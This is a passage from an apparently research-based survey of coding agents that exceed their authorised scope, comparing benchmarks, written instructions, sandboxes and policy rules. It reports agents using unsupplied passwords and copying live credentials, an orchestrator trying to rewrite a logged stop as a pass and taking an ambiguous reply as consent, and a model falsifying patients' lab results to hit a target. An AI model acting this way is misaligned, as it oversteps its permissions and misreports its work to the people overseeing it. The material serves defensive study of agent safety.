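| OverEager-Bench, Qu and colleagues | A forbidden outcome from a prepared list | Harmless requests in varied wording | 0.2% to 27.7% of runs |
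| SNARE, Qu and colleagues | A forbidden outcome, or any unrequested addition or deletion of a file | Added pressure, with more runs on troublesome types | 19.51% of runs |
| UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues | A wrong target, or a broader action than necessary | Only one of 32 versions of each task is fully explicit | 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs |
| OverAct, Zhang and colleagues | Tool calls beyond the minimum | Requests at three levels of precision | 1.18 to 2.39 times the minimum |
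| AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues | A listed action from the task's contract | Pressures based on real cases, some of them malicious | 19.2% of runs |

OverAct's ratio can't be converted into a share of runs, because one run with many extra calls raises it as much as many runs with one extra call each. The lists of forbidden actions miss whatever their writers did not foresee, which makes the resulting rates too low. SNARE's file rule counts harmless changes as well, so its rate is too high.

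None of the figures estimates how often agents overstep in everyday work. SNARE, by Qu and colleagues, says its figure measures how often they could elicit the behaviour, not how common it is. The other benchmarks also use tasks chosen to allow overstepping. A developer who mostly asks for small changes to a disposable copy of the code probably sees a much lower rate. Comparisons within one benchmark, such as the effect of naming the target, are more useful.

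### Hard cases

In the earlier conflict over a checkout page outside the two permitted folders, the explicit folder limit is better read as overriding any permission the task implies, because the developer wrote the limit for a reason the agent may not know. Without that limit, editing the page would almost certainly be in scope.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about such conflicts. Qu and colleagues include only tasks that an agent can finish without triggering a trap, and AuthorizationBench likewise leaves a permitted way to finish the task. This makes their verdicts fairer, but it excludes cases in which an agent must leave the job unfinished to stay in scope.

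In one run that Qu and colleagues recorded, the agent completed a deployment to staging with a database password that the user had never given it. Nothing prevented the agent from reading the file containing the password. AuthorizationBench adopts the principle that the ability to do something is not permission to do it. This is clearly right for passwords, because a password on a laptop may be there for another job.

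SNARE's main example is less clear. The user asks the agent to migrate a database and reuse the existing configuration, which contains live credentials. Using those credentials seems at least arguably permitted. However, all four combinations shown copied them in plain text into a new script, which is much harder to defend because the script could have referred to them by name.

Permission can also be ambiguous after the agent has asked for it. If the agent writes "Shall I run the migration and remove the unused columns?" and the developer replies "yes, go ahead", the reply appears to cover both actions, but a developer focused on the migration may have skimmed the second half. The agent could avoid this problem by asking about the deletion separately. In AuthorizationBench, a simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal outside the contract, so it never approves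 one carelessly. Zhang and colleagues note that real users may be inconsistent and that how an agent frames a request can influence them.

People disagree with the benchmarks about what is in scope, even with time to think. Human raters judged 340 of the extra tool calls in OverAct and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was precise, they found 93.3% of the extra calls unwanted and none wanted. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the scope of the user's literal words, which they measure, from what the user would like and what a company's rules allow.

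### Asking and guessing

Zhang and colleagues also offer a simple model of why agents do too much. Let θ be the probability that a tool call is necessary, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary call, and c⁺ the cost of making an unnecessary one. Making the call has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺, and skipping it costs θc⁻. The call is worth making when

`θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)`

If an omission is four times as bad as an unnecessary call, the threshold is 0.2, so an agent following this rule will make a call even when it is 80% likely to be unnecessary. The researchers present this as an interpretation of the pattern, not a finding about what happens inside a model. Ji and colleagues suspect training causes the bias, because rewards for completed tasks favour acting over holding back.

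The model leaves out the option of asking, but it is easy to add. If p is the probability that a guess is right, L the time lost to a wrong guess and q the time a question takes, then asking loses less time on average whenever (1 − p)L > q. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a database address belongs to staging, and a question takes two minutes. If a mistake would change the live orders table and take eight hours to repair, the expected loss from guessing is 24 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the worst outcome is ten minutes spent rebuilding a disposable test copy, the expected loss is 30 seconds, so the agent should proceed without asking.

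By this standard, the most worrying result in Ji and colleagues' study is that agents acted almost as often when more was at stake. How often they asked the user a question depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs inside Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% inside OpenCode, an open-source agent. The harness also mattered, and Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs inside Codex but 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user explains this difference, but they did not test the tool's effect separately.

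In OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 completed 17 more tasks safely per 100 runs than Haiku 4.5, but it also exceeded its authorised scope in 18 more. That trade-off could be acceptable where mistakes are easy to undo, but it is a very bad one on a production system.

There is suggestive evidence that asking the user prevents breaches. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing went out of scope in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work, but agents were not randomly assigned to ask, and they may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easy to notice. OverAct instructed agents to seek clarification, which lowered the ratio of calls to 1.09. It also lowered the share of necessary calls they made to 74%, mostly because the benchmark records no tool call when an agent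 asks. This loss would probably be smaller with a real user who answered.

Having the agent question itself takes fewer resources but is less dependable. On the less precise OverAct requests, asking models to justify each planned call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, while making them remove unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74. More reasoning effort did not help in AuthorizationBench either, where the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

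The user can avoid many of these questions by adding a few words to name the target exactly. Even then, about a third of the runs in which Ji and colleagues' agents acted were not safe successes.

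## Limits stated in instructions

In the gift-note spec, the ban on production is one line of text. Several studies have measured how well agents follow such instructions when nothing else stops them, and compliance depends heavily on the kind of rule and how many other rules come with it.

### Three modes of enforcement

All spec tools have the developer write down the intent first. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) sorts them into three modes according to what holds the agent to that intent afterwards.

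In the persuasion mode, the controls are instructions to the model. Hartman's example is superpowers, a set of written skills for coding agents that includes an unconditional rule to write tests first. The model can ignore that rule or edit the tests. In the front-loaded structure mode, the team puts its effort into a strong spec and plan, then largely trusts the agent to build what they describe. Hartman places GitHub's Spec Kit here because its tests are optional and no code stops the agent from departing from the plan. The remaining mode uses controls the agent cannot edit. An ordinary program decides which step comes next, a person approves each gate, the tests are locked, and work counts as passing only when a test runner confirms it.

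Only the last of these is an enforced limit, since a detailed plan is still text that the agent can ignore. A rule that an agent follows 95% of the time prevents a lot of damage, although nobody should rely on it where a single breach is unacceptable. Hartman therefore goes too far when he argues that a control is not a control if a non-deterministic worker can ignore it. Hartman, who works at the data company Databricks, built Consort to demonstrate the mode he favours. His claim that it produces more maintainable code is a preregistered hypothesis that has not yet been tested.

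### A workflow made of instructions

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) gives the most detailed account of using written instructions to limit an agent in practice. Abdo and Brom's workflow for Claude Code relies almost entirely on such instructions, so the model has to apply the limits to itself. Work passes through six stages: a record of product decisions, a spec, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user has to approve each stage's document before the next stage begins. A subagent, which is a separate agent that the main one starts for a single job, also checks each document against a fixed list of defects. Claude Code restricts this subagent to read-only tools, which is the workflow's only enforced limit.

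During execution, the main agent (the orchestrator) hands each task to a new subagent (the executor), along with a standard paragraph limiting the executor to the files that the task lists. For the gift note, one task might list a single new script in `migrations/`.

The orchestrator also checks for undeclared changes. Before a round of work, it records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder. After each block of tasks, it takes a new inventory and compares it with the first. If a file has changed and no task so far has declared it, the orchestrator must log the change and stop the round. It must not undo the change on its own initiative.

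Abdo and Brom analysed nine features in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, two book revisions and the paper itself. Agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. The logs contain 247 block checks. The orchestrator flagged 11 of them, and four of those stopped the round:

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software | 6 | 3 |
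| Orchestrator, working outside any task | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt unlisted files | 1 | 0 |
| Executor | 1 | 1 |

Only one stop therefore concerned something an agent had done. The executor had run a syntax check that nobody requested, and the check left cache files behind.

That was the only undeclared change in the output folder that the logs show the executor making, and it mostly kept to its declared files. But it broke other rules. In one feature, it deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation and refactored code that nobody had asked it to change. It also wrote scratch files outside the output folder, where the check could not detect them.

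The orchestrator, which was judging its own checks, did worse. In one project it logged a stop and then, seconds later, tried to change the entry to a pass. The edit changed the wrong row, so the stop is still in the log, but work continued and the next check came four minutes later. In another project it twice deleted, without asking, files left by the sync software. It also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, and at least three times it took a new baseline that included changes made outside any task.

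The approval gates had the same weakness. The orchestrator once asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited them and sent them out within two minutes, and the authors later ordered it to reverse the replacement.

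Some of these violations are less serious than they sound, because the authors had requested or authorised most of the work the orchestrator did outside tasks during a round, and the workflow had no procedure for accepting new requests mid-round. The orchestrator also broke a rule on the side of caution. Its instructions called for one review per document, but in three projects repeat reviews used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Six repeat reviews found a blocking defect in the revised document after the previous report had listed none.

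The executor's better record may come from its short context, which held one task and one list of files. The orchestrator had to weigh user requests, sync errors and its own earlier decisions in sessions long enough that some ran out of context. This is a guess, because the study has no control condition. It has no runs without the file lists or the check, so it can't show whether either prevented anything.

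The 11 flagged checks out of 247 also can't be read as a breach rate, because the orchestrator wrote the records and the check misses a second change to a file that an earlier task has declared. The authors designed the workflow, were its only users, and used Claude Code to analyse logs it had written. They disclose all of this, and their examples of failure are probably more reliable than their counts.

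### A written cap on a loop

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. In the study, agents translated a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. In eight runs, the researchers' own harness, CodeScribe, enforced each agent's limits in code. In three more, Claude Code ran a similar loop with the limits stated only in the prompt.

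The prompt limited the writing agent to 30 iterations, or calls to the model, per pass. Passes frequently exceeded this limit, and one reached 67, even though the task was ordinary and put no pressure on the agent to ignore the limit. No CodeScribe pass exceeded its limit, as expected, because the program would have cut it off.

A model has to keep count to obey a cap stated in its instructions. CodeScribe shows the model its iteration number and remaining budget at every step, but the researchers could not control what Claude Code sent to the model. Some of the overrun may therefore come from miscounting, which would be a reason to have a program do the counting.

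Despite the overruns, the prompt-limited loop running Claude Opus 5 finished 13 and 15 files in its two runs, compared with 12 to 15 for CodeScribe with the same model. It cost $1.18 and $1.88 per file, compared with about $1 for CodeScribe, but the two harnesses also differ in other ways, such as how they reuse earlier context. Enforcement caused problems for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, which often ran into CodeScribe's restrictions on commands. Each of its CodeScribe runs finished only three files, at about $2 per file. Its single run in the prompt-limited loop also finished three, at $1.12 per file.

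### Many constraints at once

A real request usually includes several limits. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 358 tasks from 23 code repositories, each with a list of engineering constraints such as "only modify files under this folder" or "reproduce the bug before fixing it". They derived the types of constraint from real developers' interactions with agents, then used a language model to write specific constraints for each task. Fixed rules check whether the agent followed some constraints and a language model judges the rest, using both the changed code and the agent's trajectory.

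Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source agent, performed best of 19 combinations of model and harness. It met 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every check in only 19.0% of tasks. It completed 43.6% of tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it produced working code but broke a constraint.

Simple multiplication explains much of the drop. If an agent meets each constraint with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it meets all n of them is

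`P(all met) = pⁿ`

If failures are independent, an agent that follows each line of the eight-line gift-note spec 90% of the time would follow all eight in 43% of runs. ANCHOR has 2,836 single constraints and 600 checks on how constraints combine, about 9.6 per task. The best system passed 69.0% of these checks. By the same calculation, it would pass every check on an average task about 2.8% of the time.

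The measured 19.0% is nearly seven times what the formula predicts, so the independence assumption is wrong here. Failures tend to occur together. For example, an agent that never reproduces the bug fails both the constraint to reproduce it and the check that reproduction came before the fix. Tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of constraints, so more of them finish with no violations than the formula predicts. The formula is still useful as a warning, because an agent would have to meet each of ten independent constraints about 99% of the time to satisfy all ten in nine runs out of ten.

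The 19.0% figure probably understates the agents' performance somewhat. A task counts as failed even when the agent follows instructions by giving up a low-priority constraint for a more important one. Five engineers also audited the constraints in 50 tasks and judged 6% of those constraints impossible to meet or certain to block the task. If such constraints are spread evenly, about four in ten tasks contain at least one.

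Compliance also varied with the kind of constraint. Averaged over 14 combinations, agents met 72.4% of constraints on dependencies, 68.7% on security and 66.6% on the scope of changes, but only 50.1% on workflow and 41.0% on reporting. Zhu and colleagues point out that the easier categories contain many prohibitions, which a cautious agent can satisfy by leaving something alone. The ban on production is one such prohibition. But the security figure comes from only 49 constraints, and a ban that fails three times in ten would not protect live orders.

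Agents had particular trouble with constraints on order. They passed 46.7% of the checks when a constraint required one step to come before another, against 58.1% when it required both steps in any order. This matters for rules such as "ask before you run the migration". Part of the gap may be judging error, because the language-model judge agreed less with human engineers on questions of order.

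### Following the text too closely

Agents can also cause problems by following instruction files that weren't updated when the code changed. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradict the code. In one, the instructions are to use `print` for messages, but all the existing code uses `logging`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

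The experiment has 320 runs. In the 160 without extra guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the agent receives the two sources. The harness delivers the instruction file as part of a user message, whereas the code arrives as tool output. AI companies train models to rank tool output lower so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot take over the agent. The other half of the experiment fits this explanation. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation and that the agent should report any conflict. The share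 of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped.

It is less clear that the agents were wrong. A line such as "use `print`" could be out of date, or it could be a new policy that the team hasn't yet applied to its old code. Xu and Wu tested only the first situation. Their sentence would probably backfire in the second, for example if a new rule forbids logging customers' addresses and all the existing code still logs them. Rewriting nine files to add one feature is much harder to defend in either case.

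Agents also tend to keep changing code when a user keeps asking. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer asked agents ten times in a row to refactor a codebase (reorganise the code without changing what it does), without ever saying what to improve. Standard quality measures improved mostly in the first turn, yet the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns across 60 codebases and five models.

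Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the smaller programs, after about three turns on average. When asked again, it resumed, and its changes added up to nearly seven times the program's original length. On the larger programs, it edited code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. A keyword search identified those statements, so the figure may include replies that only sounded like refusals.

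Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance. The edits were arguably within the authorised scope, because the user had asked for them. The more useful lesson is that an agent can say the work is finished and still continue in the next turn, so a team that wants a hard stop has to put one in the harness.

### Targets that conflict with a constraint

The agent gives up little by keeping the constraints in ANCHOR. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when keeping a constraint means missing a target. Each of its 40 scenarios gives the agent a role with written ethical, legal or safety limits, a multi-step task, and a numerical target. The environment has a loophole that lets the agent reach the target dishonestly.

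In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model changed the lab results of the other 25 so they would pass the screening. Its instructions were to recruit only patients who genuinely met the criteria, but no enforced limit kept it from overwriting medical records.

Li and colleagues ran each scenario in two versions, one demanding the result outright and the other only stating that much depended on it. Four language models scored the severity of each run, and no person checked the scores. The researchers counted a run as a violation when the median score indicated an intentional breach. Violation rates for the 12 models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8%. Nine of the 12 had rates of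 25% or higher.

The outright demand led to slightly more violations than the softer wording. Out of 473 pairs of runs, 109 ended in a violation under both versions, 50 only under the demand, and 30 only under the softer wording. Setting mattered much more in one comparison of two nearly identical tasks that involved checking statistics. Models violated their limits in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. This suggests that the results of testing a written rule in one setting may not carry over to another.

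The violations don't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, most recognised the large majority of their violations as unethical. Explaining a rule at greater length may therefore help less than removing the target that conflicts with it, or taking away write access to the records. The scenarios are artificial and deliberately tempting, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such violations happen in ordinary work.

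### The case for written limits

Written limits are still worth having. Each takes only a sentence and can have a large effect, as in Xu and Wu's experiment or in the overeager-agent study, where removing a scope statement raised the rate of out-of-scope runs. Written limits can also express intentions that are very hard to enforce with a rule outside the model, such as "keep the fix small" or "don't restructure code you weren't asked about". They also give other checks something to compare against. For example, the file inventory in Abdo and Brom's workflow would be meaningless without the lists of declared files.

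Few projects seem to use even this much. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) surveyed 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declare permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha calls the result indicative because the search program was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases. It could easily have missed limits written in ordinary prose, and some developers keep permissions in personal settings outside the repository. Still, the gap is probably too large to be entirely measurement error.

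Newer models have not consistently followed written limits better than older ones. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found lower violation rates in five families and higher rates in four. The only two changes that clearly exceeded chance were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. In ANCHOR, GLM-5.1 passed 60.0% of checks in one harness and 60.5% in the other, against 58.0% and 60.6% for GLM-5. The zero rate for Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a model can resist strong pressure across a whole benchmark, although with 40 scenarios the true failure rate could still be almost 9%.

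A developer therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make a written limit safer, and should consider how much harm a breach of each limit would do. A written rule is enough to restrict edits to `src/orders/`, because anyone can spot a breach in the list of changed files before merging the work. It isn't enough to stop the agent from running the migration against production, because the live table will already have changed by the time anyone reads the log.

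## Limits enforced by the operating environment

A company that wants to keep an agent off its production database can have the operating system enforce the ban. A sandbox does this by restricting the agent's file access, network access and privileges. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Boundary-Bench to test how coding agents perform under all three restrictions.

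### Files, network and privileges

Boundary-Bench uses Linux's read-only mounts to protect the folders that hold the operating system and its programs, and most of the user's home folder. The project folder, some temporary folders and the harness's own folders stay writable. A write anywhere else fails with an ordinary system error. The agent can still read everything, so this restriction doesn't keep files secret.

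**Network.** All outgoing traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to domains on an allow-list and refuses the rest. A firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's account that bypasses the proxy. The Boundary-Bench list has 205 domains, mostly code hosts and package repositories. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for OpenAI's own use of Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

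**Privileges.** The agent runs as an ordinary user instead of root, the Linux administrator account. It can't switch to root, and the programs it starts can't gain extra rights, so it can't install software system-wide or change the firewall. The other two restrictions depend on this one, because a process running as root could remove them.

### Credentials for one task

In the gift-note example, an allow-list that includes staging and omits production probably wouldn't enforce the ban during the migration. Anthropic warns that most database drivers can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host, because they ignore the proxy. Anthropic suggests exempting the script that needs the database, but the script then runs with the developer's full access. The migration, the most dangerous step of the job, would therefore run outside the sandbox.

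The login then has to enforce the ban. If the agent's only password is for a staging-only account, production will reject it wherever the script runs. This works only if the developer hasn't saved a production password somewhere the script can read.

A credential can also expire when the task it was issued for ends. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system designed to prevent "lingering authority", in which a permission for one subtask stays valid after the subtask ends. PORTICO issues time-limited tokens and revokes each one as soon as its subtask is complete. The agent would lose access to staging once the column existed, before it started on the order code.

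Codex cloud runs the agent in containers that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it makes secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts. This is a strong protection, but it doesn't suit a migration in which the agent itself has to log in.

Claude Code can instead mask a credential. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to hosts the user has chosen. This prevents the agent from copying the real key into a new script, which several agents did in the SNARE study. Masking doesn't restrict what the agent does with the key on the chosen hosts.

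Masking is optional and relies on an experimental setting. By default, sandboxed commands can read saved cloud and SSH keys. They also inherit any credentials in the environment of the program that started them, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

### What makes an enforced limit reliable

An enforced limit is dependable when every relevant action passes through it, child processes inherit it, the agent can't edit it, and a failure in enforcement blocks the action. Products meet these conditions to different degrees.

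Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, or the web tools, hooks, and MCP servers that run on the developer's machine. Covering all of these requires running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine, or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

In Boundary-Bench, Codex and Claude Code, the restrictions on a sandboxed command extend to every process it starts. A test command may start a script that starts a compiler, and a limit on the test command alone would not cover the script or the compiler.

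**Protection from editing.** Some settings files are inside the project folder, where the agent can normally write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to them, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions. This protection disappears if the user turns off file isolation. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) calls an employer's centrally managed policy the only layer of control a user can't unset.

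**Behaviour on failure.** Before each run, Boundary-Bench checks that every restriction is active, and it discards the attempt if one isn't. By default, Claude Code instead runs commands unsandboxed if its sandbox can't start. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow it, but an existing allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. One setting makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable, and another turns off retries outside the sandbox.

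Isolation software can also have faults of its own, which is a good reason to limit the credentials as well.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

| Default | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex on the developer's machine (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Writable folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds | The current workspace and temporary folders |
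| Network | No domain allowed at first; each new one needs a decision | Off; a command that needs it requires approval |
| Protected parts of the project | Settings, hooks, shell startup files and parts of `.git` | All of `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |

The Claude Code column, apart from its first and last rows, describes the sandbox once the user has turned it on.

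Codex has the safer default for shell commands because it runs them in a sandbox without any setup. Once both sandboxes are on, they are fairly similar, but Claude Code is stricter about network access. If a Codex user turns network access on, commands can reach any address unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature. Claude Code continues to apply its list of permitted domains in most modes.

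### The cost of restrictions

Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 pairings of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as building software or setting up a server. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, 9,612 trials in all:

- **Control:** the agent runs as root, with an open network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, and nothing else changes.
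- **NIST-derived high:** all the restrictions on files, network and privileges apply. The name refers to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose catalogue of security controls inspired them.

Every pairing succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level. Grok 4.5 lost the least success, 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most, 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. The costs below are for one pass through all 89 tasks:

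| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
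| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

With only three trials per task, small differences between pairings mean little.

Seven tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. Six require the agent to write to a location the policy makes read-only. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for AI models and datasets that isn't on the allow-list. Thirteen trials passed the seventh anyway by submitting the expected number, which the models may have memorised. Davidovich and colleagues kept all seven in the main results, which is reasonable because a company with this policy would face the same conflicts. Excluding them, the drop in success rate ranges from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Sonnet 5.

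The seven impossible tasks also account for most of Grok's extra cost. One pass through them cost about $1.28 at the control level and $47.85 under the strictest policy, based on subtracting the published totals for the other 82 tasks. Grok's cost on those 82 tasks rose by 68%. A spending cap in the harness would have prevented much of this waste.

Most of the drop in success came from losing root access. On the 82 possible tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents became ordinary users, and then to 65.1% when the remaining restrictions were added. The order probably matters, because a later restriction can only break tasks that still worked. Developers usually run agents under their own accounts rather than as root, so many teams may already be experiencing most of this drop.

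The drop in agents' success was also fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can therefore roughly estimate how much a policy will lower agents' success rate by running known solutions under it before testing any agents.

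The headline losses are slightly too high because some of the benchmark's tests checked for results only in the usual system folders. On one task, agents built the SQLite database program correctly inside the project folder but scored 0%. A corrected test passed 80.6% of the same trials.

The researchers all work at Accomplish AI, a company in this market that paid for the study. They conclude that benchmarks should routinely include policies like theirs. They have released the code, so others can check the results. The study measures the drawbacks of the restrictions but provides no evidence on how much harm they prevent.

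### How agents respond to refusals

Agents rarely gave up on the 82 possible tasks. Between the control level and the strictest policy, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%.

Under the strictest policy, about a third of the trials with complete records had at least one refusal. Trials with a network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 for privilege refusals and exactly one for file refusals. Package installers retry a blocked host automatically, and their retries can't be distinguished from the agent's in the records, so the higher network figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent kept trying.

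Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks and read all 200 restricted runs to find out why they cost more. Under the restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and rebuilt its tools from source code or found substitute data.

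Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on why the policy blocked the original route. If a host is missing from the allow-list only because nobody thought to add it, the agent can reasonably get the same package from a permitted host. But if the company left the host out because it distrusts the package, that workaround obeys the limit while defeating its purpose. A system error doesn't give the reason for a block, and the agents in Boundary-Bench received no description of the policy. Describing the limits in advance, as Codex does with its own sandbox, might save some of the effort spent on workarounds, but the study didn't test that.

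### Removing tools and restricting the environment

A team can also limit an agent by giving it fewer tools, which seems to reduce its performance much less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Claude Code and OpenCode give the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives it only a shell for running commands. Liu and Han also repeated runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance.

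No harness led consistently. Averaged over four models on the larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning one harness. Repeat runs would therefore help show whether gaps such as the 8.4 points between Claude Code and Codex on WildClawBench reflect more than run-to-run variation.

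The harnesses' scores did differ with some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

Removing tools probably hinders agents so little because the shell can do the same work. An agent without an editing tool can still edit a file by running a command, so removing that tool doesn't protect `src/orders/` if the shell can write there. Making the folder read-only is a stronger limit because no tool can write to it, so the agent has to find another approach or fail.

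The two studies are only loosely comparable. Liu and Han swapped whole harnesses, which also differ in their instructions and in how they shorten long conversations. Fixing a bug also rarely requires changes to the whole system. Liu and Han kept the environment constant by blocking all network access except to the model. In early runs with web access, agents had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials.

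A poor match between model and harness can lower scores more than sandbox restrictions do. In an extra experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 71.9% in Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build, without restrictions in either harness. That 37-point difference is about twice the model's drop in Codex under the strictest policy.

### What a sandbox cannot judge

A sandbox can check a path, an address or an account, but it can't check whether an operation is what the user wanted. Suppose the agent writes its script in `migrations/`, logs in to staging with the staging password, adds the `gift_note` column, and also drops the two columns that look unused. The sandbox and the database permit every operation, although dropping those columns is out of scope. A database account with fewer privileges wouldn't help much, because in PostgreSQL and MySQL an account that can add columns to a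 table can also drop them.

Network limits have the same weakness. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let private data out, because by default the proxy checks a request's destination but not its contents.

Research on access control has mostly overlooked harmless-looking actions that go beyond the user's request. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in his survey deals with them. Distinguishing a command that adds a database column from one that drops a column requires a rule about what the command means.

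In the example, the sandbox and the staging password confine the mistake to test data only until someone releases the change. Developers write migration scripts to be run again on the live database. If nobody notices the extra lines, the company's release process will drop the two columns from production, using a login that has permission to do so.

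## Machine-checked rules on tool calls

A program could catch the two dropped columns by recognising the commands in the migration script, but someone first has to write down what it should look for. A policy rule defines this in three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the check, the condition is what must be true for the rule to apply, and the consequence is what the harness then does. In the example, the trigger could be an attempt to save a file in `migrations/`, the condition that the file contains a command to drop a column, and the consequence that the harness refuses to save it.

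### Rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language for rules of this form. The gift-note spec's ban on production could look like this:

```
rule @no_production_writes
trigger run_sql
check
    writes_data
    !is_staging_address
enforce
    stop
end
```

`run_sql` is a tool that sends a command to a database. The rule applies only if every line under `check` is true. Each line names a predicate, a short function that returns true or false. Someone has to write these functions in Python. The exclamation mark means "not". The rule refuses writes to every address except staging, so it also blocks writes to a production address that nobody thought to list.

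AgentSpec offers four consequences for breaking a rule. `stop` ends the whole task, `user_inspection` lets a person decide whether to proceed, and `invoke_action` runs an action chosen in advance. `llm_self_examine` informs the model of the violation and has it plan a different step. This last option is probably the weakest, because the model still determines the next step.

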